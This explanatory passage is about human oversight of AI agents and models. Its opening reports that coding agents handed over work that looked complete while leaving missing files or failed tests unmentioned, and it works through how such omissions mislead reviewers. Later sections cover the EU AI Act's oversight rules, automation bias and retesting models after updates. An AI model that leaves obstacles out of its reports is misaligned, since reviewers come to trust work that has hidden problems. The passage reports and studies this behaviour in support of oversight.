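An agent that can't find a file or run a test may finish what it can and hand over work that looks complete. If it mentions the problem, the reviewer knows where to look. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models left such problems unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, but did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

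When an agent leaves obstacles out of its reports, a reviewer can infer less from the absence of a warning. Suppose obstacles affect 20 of 100 tasks. If the agent mentions 18 of them, the 82 tasks without a warning include 2 with hidden problems, or about 2%. If it mentions only 12, the other 88 include 8 with hidden problems, or about 9%. The reviewer sees fewer warnings in the second case and could easily take that as a sign of better work. In the older cockpit experiments, people were also bad at noticing problems that an automated aid failed to announce.

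The effect of the extra instructions is encouraging, because a developer can change instructions much faster than it can retrain thousands of reviewers. But an organisation that runs the same models in its own software may have to write and test similar instructions itself. It should also measure how often the agent reports trivial obstacles, since reviewers may start to ignore warnings if few of them matter.

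### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse an output.

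Under the Act as passed in 2024, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Staying alert to automation bias is harder than knowing about it. For example, Skitka's lesson on errors of omission did not reduce those errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind do little to address whether overseers can realistically do what they are supposed to do at each decision. They want organisations to train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and help them keep up the skills the work requires.

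An organisation could nominally meet the Act's description by giving its overseers a general course and a stop button, even if they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. It could test whether they can by planting errors in the outputs they review.

### How updates date a lesson

What people learn about one version of a model can be wrong about the next. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, so a reviewer who knew only the March figure would have been far too pessimistic by October. After an incompatible update, like the one that confused Marvin's partners, people who rely on what they learned about the old version are more likely to accept new errors.

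Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their tests after each update and release new descriptions with the new model. This is fairly easy when the description is a short statement of accuracy on a group of cases. Lessons like those on traffic lights take more work to update, because they also depended on records of how people used the AI, and people may use a new model differently.

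A small test can reveal a large change in a model's success rate. If the old version succeeded on 40% of tasks of a certain kind, an organisation could give the new version 20 such tasks and conclude that it had improved if it succeeded on at least 13. A model still at 40% would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time, and one that had reached 80% would fail it about 3% of the time. Small changes are much harder to detect. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the error rate, but detecting it reliably would take over 200 tasks.

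Some skills should stay useful after an AI system is updated, such as tracing a claim to its source or checking whether a result is too good to be true. But the trials described here give little evidence on how long the effects of any training last. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the workshop, and in most of the other studies people used what they had learned within the same session.
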